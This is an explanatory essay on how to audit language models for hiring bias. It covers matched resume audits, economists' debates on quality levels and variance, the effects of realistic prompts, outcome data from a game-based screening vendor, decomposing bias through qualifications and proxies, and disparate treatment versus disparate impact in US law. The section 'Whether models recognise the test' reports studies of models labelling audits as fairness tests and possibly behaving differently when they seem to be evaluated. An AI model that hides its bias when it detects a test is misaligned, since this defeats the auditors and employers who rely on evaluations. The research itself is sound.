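Grok-fast had looked like the fairest model in the study's bias test. For the finance and human-resources resumes, adding a name from any of six combinations of race and gender changed its average score by 0.0 points. The scores above suggest that this is because the model gives almost everyone about 90, which leaves little room for a name to make a difference.

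Grok-fast's scores reflected resume quality to some extent, since in all thirteen versions it gave the three resumes significantly different scores for their own jobs. It also scored the underqualified fraud-prevention candidate up to 4.8 points lower with a name than without one. So its scores were neutral except for the one candidate whose score wasn't already near the top.

The study reports very poor reliability for Grok-fast, with an intraclass correlation of 0.083, and describes the model as unstable. This is misleading. The statistic is roughly

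variation between resumes / (variation between resumes + variation between repeats)

and if a model gives nearly every resume the same score, the top of the fraction is close to zero however consistent the model is. Grok-fast's repeated scores for the same resume hardly varied. Its problem was a lack of discrimination between good and bad candidates, which an auditor could miss by looking only at whether repeated answers agree.

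In a second test, the models scored two applicants for the finance job, both of whom had worked only in the service industry. One resume was well written, and the other was full of irrelevant finance terms, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Some models gave the second applicant much more credit because of those terms. An unqualified candidate's resume in an audit should therefore include some of the job's vocabulary, or a model could reject it just by matching keywords.

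Rejecting an obviously unsuitable applicant is still an easy test, so the auditor should also report results for pairs that differ by one qualification, alongside those for equal pairs. On real software resumes, Llama 3.3 70B called a tie on 98% of the equal pairs, but also on 57% of the pairs where one candidate was better.

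## What a matched audit shows about real hiring

A matched audit measures how a model treats particular candidates in a particular prompt. Employers and regulators usually want to know something broader, such as whether a screening system disadvantages Black applicants over a year of hiring. The audit's result applies to that broader question only under certain assumptions, one of which economists were debating decades before anyone audited a language model.

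### How the quality level can create a gap

Heckman and Siegelman published the objection in 1993, and Heckman restated it in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998). A resume leaves out much that matters at work, such as reliability, so employers have to guess at it. Suppose an employer believes that two groups are equal on average in these unseen qualities, but that one group varies more. The groups can then get different results from perfectly matched resumes, even if the employer holds everyone to the same standard.

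Let *q* be how far a candidate's visible qualifications lie above the employer's cutoff, and let *s* be the spread (standard deviation) of the unseen qualities in the candidate's group. If those qualities follow a bell curve, the chance of passing is

Φ(*q* / *s*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The table uses a spread of 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B.

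| Visible qualifications | Group A passes | Group B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units below the cutoff | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| 1 unit below | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| At the cutoff | 50% | 50% |
| 1 unit above | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| 2 units above | 97.7% | 94.5% |

A candidate with a weak resume passes only if their unseen qualities are unusually good, and a candidate with a strong resume fails only if those qualities are unusually bad. Both extremes are more common in group B. So an auditor who wrote weak resumes would report discrimination against group A, and one who wrote strong resumes would report it against group B. The difference in spread can also hide real discrimination by canceling out its effect on the results.

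Heckman applied this to three audits that sent pairs of actors to apply for jobs. In Washington, only the White actor got the job in 46 of 241 pairs, and only the Black actor in 14. The figures were 19 and 9 of 197 pairs in Chicago, and 7 and 12 of 145 in Denver. Heckman argued that the quality level, which researchers rarely report, could explain such patterns without any discrimination. This is only a possibility, because the counts don't measure what the employers believed.

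### Neumark's remedy

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, showed that researchers can separate discrimination from a difference in spread by using resumes of several quality levels. Better qualifications raise the pass rate less in a group with a wider spread. In the table, going from one unit below the cutoff to one unit above raises the pass rate by 68 points for group A and 58 for group B.

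Suppose the employer also marks group B down by an amount *d*, so that its members pass with probability Φ((*q* − *d*) / *s*). With *d* = 0.3, members one unit below the cutoff pass 14.9% of the time, and those one unit above pass 71.2% of the time. An audit that used only the weak resumes would find a gap of 1 percentage point, and one that used only the strong resumes would find a gap of 13.

An auditor with both levels can recover *d*. On the bell curve, group A's pass rates correspond to −1 and +1, and group B's to −1.04 and +0.56. The same improvement moved group A by 2 and group B by 1.6, so

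*s* = 2 / 1.6 = 1.25

The midpoint of group B's two positions is −0.24, which gives

*d* = 0.24 × 1.25 = 0.3

This works only if the employer uses a cutoff, the unseen qualities follow a known distribution such as a bell curve, and a qualification is worth the same to both groups. The last condition is the most doubtful. If an employer discounts Black candidates' degrees, he responds less to their qualifications, and the calculation would show a wider spread for them even if the spreads were equal. Neumark can partly test for this when resumes vary in several ways, because a difference in spread should shrink the effect of every qualification by the same proportion.

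Bertrand and Mullainathan's study used both stronger and weaker resumes, which allowed Neumark to reanalyze it. Stronger resumes raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. The usual analysis gives a callback gap of about 3 points. Neumark estimated that employers' lower valuation of Black candidates reduced their callback rate by 5.4 to 8.6 points, while a wider spread in their unobserved qualifications raised it by 2.8 to 6.2 points.

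Discrimination may therefore have been worse than the original result suggested, but the estimates are imprecise. The ratio of the two spreads ranged from 1.15 to 1.37 and never differed significantly from 1. Only one of the four main estimates of the lower valuation was significant at the 5% level. All four became significant when Neumark kept only the qualifications that counted for more with White names, but this is less convincing because he chose those qualifications based on their results.

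Whether a gap caused by spread counts as discrimination is also disputed. Neumark regards it mostly as an artefact of testing a narrow range of quality, whereas a lower valuation would hurt real applicants at every level. A rejected applicant could fairly reply that an employer who turns them down because of a belief about their racial group is judging them by race. On either view, the measured gap correctly describes what happens at the quality level the auditor chose, but much weaker or stronger candidates may not face the same gap.

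### Whether the argument applies to a language model

A language model never meets the people it recommends, so it may have no beliefs about their unseen qualities. The favoured group can still change with the quality level whenever qualifications affect decisions more for one group than for another. For example, Wang, Shen and Thaler found that models gave women and Black candidates more credit for work experience. Under Neumark's calculation, this would count as a wider spread in unseen qualities among White men, although the models may simply have weighted experience differently across groups.

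An auditor of a model hardly needs the calculation. Field researchers get few responses from each employer and have to infer the rest, but an auditor can have a model evaluate the same candidate at ten levels of quality under every name. The auditor can then measure the gap at each level without assuming a bell curve, and weight each gap by the share of real applicants at that level to estimate the gap for the whole pool. If 60% of applicants were one unit below the cutoff in the table and 40% were one unit above, group B would be ahead by about 1 point.

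The levels have to include some at which the model's decisions vary. When Chen and Xiao asked models for yes-or-no shortlisting decisions, most of the models shortlisted everybody, so their decisions could not show a gap.

Counting qualifications is only a rough way to set resumes' qualification levels. *Can AI Judge You?* estimates how much each qualification affects a model's score. In 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, some required qualifications mattered more than others, so removing one could weaken a resume slightly or severely. Numerical scores reflected such changes more reliably than yes-or-no decisions did.

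### When one candidate is clearly better

A gap between equal candidates can also be a poor guide to decisions between unequal ones. For example, a program might always pick the better candidate and break ties between a man and a woman by picking the woman. In a matched audit, it would pick the woman every time, which looks like extreme bias. If only 5% of real comparisons between a man and a woman were ties, and men and women were equally qualified overall, it would pick the woman 52.5% of the time.

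A matched audit can also miss discrimination that would occur in real hiring. For example, a program might give women half as much credit as men for professional certificates. If the matched resumes list no certificates, the audit will not detect this difference, however many women the program would reject in practice.

Few audits test names and resume quality together. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* tests them on separate pairs. *Fairness Is Not Enough* combines them on a small scale, and *Can AI Judge You?* puts 80 Indian names, 40 men's and 40 women's, on each resume.

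Auditors could also test pairs of resumes that differ by one qualification, switch the names, and count how often the better-qualified candidate wins with each arrangement of names. Employers could then see how often a name overturns a real advantage.

### What a realistic prompt changes

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether a model's behavior with a simple prompt predicts its behavior with a more realistic one. They put names associated with Black or White men or women on real IT resumes, told the models not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview each candidate. With the simple prompt, racial gaps in interview rates were at most about 2 percentage points in four open models.

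They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps that appeared, for Meta or for other companies, favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

Meta's description praised diversity, which might have explained the result. But when the researchers removed those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size.

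Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That instruction raises the cutoff, so the same resumes fall further below it. By Heckman and Siegelman's reasoning, this alone could change the gap. The company description might have a similar effect if a model associates Meta with selective hiring. Comparing prompts that produce the same overall acceptance rate would help separate the effect of the cutoff from other effects of the wording.

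The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 resumes on which its decision had changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no mention of either.

Editing the open models' internal activity worked better. The researchers found the directions in which this activity differed for Black and White people and for men and women, then shifted the activity for every input to the midpoint along those directions. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test. This is good evidence that race and gender caused the gaps, rather than some other feature of the names.

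These models are several generations old, and most of the prompts had no detailed job description, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current hiring systems. The results also depended on context, which is a reason to run an audit with the employer's actual prompt.

### Whether models recognise the test

A bare prompt with near-identical candidates may also reveal that it is a bias test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports how often three models labelled a hiring audit as a fairness test when they had to choose a label.

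| Model | Transparent comparison | Disguised comparison | Single resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 48% | 10% |
| Terra | 100% | 71% | 44% |
| Gemini | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Disguising the comparison helped with two of the models, and showing one resume at a time helped more. The figures may overstate how often a model would notice unprompted, since offering "fairness test" as an answer suggests the idea. Gemini's 96% for a single resume could mean that it recognises tests very well or picks this label for almost anything.

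A model that recognises a test may still behave as usual. None of the three models showed a gap between Black and White candidates that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, either when rating candidates or when ranking disguised ones. For Sonnet 5, the gap was 0.04 standard deviations in the ratings and 0.06 in the rankings. But the interval for its rankings ran from −0.20 to 0.32, so a moderate gap in either direction is still possible.

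Research outside hiring gives mixed evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open models all distinguish internally between tests and ordinary use. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they appeared to be observed.

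Wording that draws attention to bias can change a model's answers. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) had six open models choose pronouns for people with various physical features. When the prompt mentioned gender, the models used "they" more and "he" less. Gao and Kreiss describe this as a shift in behaviour and don't claim that the models knew they were being tested.

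*Value Leakage* (2026) includes a more direct experiment, on a task unrelated to hiring. A note telling the models that the prompt was an evaluation greatly reduced their bias. Without the note, most of them showed little sign of suspecting a test. The study concludes that hidden suspicion probably hadn't shaped the original answers, because the note would have changed nothing if the models had already suspected a test.

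Hiring auditors could easily add a note telling the model that it is being tested. If the note shrinks the gap between groups, an audit that the model identifies as a test will probably understate its bias.

### What outcome data can reveal

Researchers can count which real applicants get through instead of inventing candidates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The applicants had played online games, made by the vendor pymetrics, that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics built a model from how current employees played, and the model recommended or rejected each applicant.

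The study shows what a matched audit can miss, but its figures don't apply to resume screening because this system used neither resumes nor a language model.

Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the 0.8 rule of thumb. The researchers also examined each position separately, and counted adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. After correcting for testing many positions, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.3% of 883 positions, which received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants.

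Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains how pooling results across jobs can hide racial disparities. For example, a tool might recommend Black applicants often for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. If those rates are 70% and 30%, White applicants are recommended 50% of the time for both, and equal numbers apply for each kind of job, the pooled rate is 50% for both groups. The summary also says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact, but in the paper that figure is a share of applications. The share of applicants who applied to at least one such position is 30.7%.

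A name-swap audit of these models would have found no difference in their recommendations, because the models received only data from the games.

Outcome data has its own weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they can't tell whether rejected applicants were less suitable. More than 60% of applicants didn't report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the analysis. The 0.8 threshold is also a convention, and Wilson, Kang and colleagues point out that no evidence shows it is better than 0.7 or 0.9.

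The study also followed people from one application to the next, which matched audits seldom do. Among applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than the researchers would expect if the decisions were independent. When they ran the same analysis on Kline and colleagues' field experiment, the rejections were consistent with independent decisions. A small gap in each decision may therefore do more harm when many employers use the same system, because the same people can be rejected every time.

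### Disparities that run through qualifications

Resume screening can also produce a disparity that a matched audit doesn't detect. Suppose a model selects everyone with a college degree and rejects everyone else, and 50% of group A but only 30% of group B have a degree. Group B's selection rate is then 0.6 times group A's. In a matched set, all the candidates have a degree or none do, so the gap is zero. The audit correctly shows that the model treats equally qualified candidates the same, but it doesn't show whether the job requires a degree.

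In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to keep such differences in the test and measure them separately. They created 60,884 resumes for five occupations, using US survey data to give men and women of different races realistic combinations of age, education, experience and state of residence. They drew each person's first name from records for that gender and age, and the surname from records for that race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a resume, which models scored from 0 to 100.

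They divide the average gap between men and women into three parts:

total gap = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The qualifications are education and years of experience, and the proxies are name and address. The effect of qualifications can depend on whether the names have already changed, so the researchers calculate it both ways and take the average. Write *Y*(*b*, *r*) for the average score of male candidates if their qualifications follow pattern *b* and their proxies follow pattern *r*, where each pattern is typical of men (*m*) or women (*w*). The effect through qualifications is

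½ × {[*Y*(*m*, *m*) − *Y*(*w*, *m*)] + [*Y*(*m*, *w*) − *Y*(*w*, *w*)]}

If the four averages were 72, 70, 71 and 70, in that order, this would be ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5 points. The same calculation for proxies gives 0.5 points. The two add up to the 2-point difference between 72 and 70.

Yu and colleagues ran 120 tests covering race and gender. In 53, qualifications and proxies both had a significant effect. Six had a significant effect only through qualifications, and another six only through proxies. In six more, direct and indirect effects cancelled, so an auditor who looked only at average scores would have found no significant gap and called the results fair.

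The most common result in tests without a photo, a direct effect in 49 of 80, is harder to interpret because the resumes didn't state race or gender. The researchers suggest that the models inferred these from details such as names and then used them. But an effect that depends on the name should count as a proxy effect. When a variable had too many categories, the researchers merged some of them, and if they did this with names, they may have lost some of what a name reveals about gender or race. It is safer to add the direct and proxy effects together, since neither runs through the qualifications.

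The dataset also simplifies real applicants. It treats first names as depending only on gender and age, so it omits links between names and social class. It uses people who already have jobs to represent applicants, and reduces their qualifications to education and years of experience. The researchers have not yet tested the method on a model with a known bias to see whether it estimates that bias correctly. For now, the method's estimates are a useful supplement to a matched audit but are not precise enough to replace one.

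### Equal treatment and neutral criteria in law

US law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, for example by interviewing Greg and rejecting Jamal when their resumes are equal. Disparate impact means using an apparently neutral criterion that disadvantages a group, such as a degree requirement. An employer can defend such a criterion by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

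A matched audit mainly provides evidence of disparate treatment. According to Neumark, US courts let organizations that run such audits file discrimination claims based on the results. Selection rates like those from pymetrics are evidence of disparate impact. They can be enough to start an investigation, but they don't prove that an employer broke the law. Executive Order 14281 of 2025 put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the order's effect on employment law was still unclear.

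New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, focuses on selection rates. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026). The companies that sell the tools have no duties under the law and can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

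Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because employers have considerable discretion in deciding whether it covers them. Sharma and Molamohammadi also cite an analysis of 116 audits that found missing demographic data and opaque methods.

The audits compare groups' selection rates, so an employer can comply without testing whether equally qualified candidates get equal treatment. The audits can also miss disparities in particular jobs. City guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues interpret the worked example in that guidance as combining all the data. Similar pooling hid the adverse impact in the pymetrics data.
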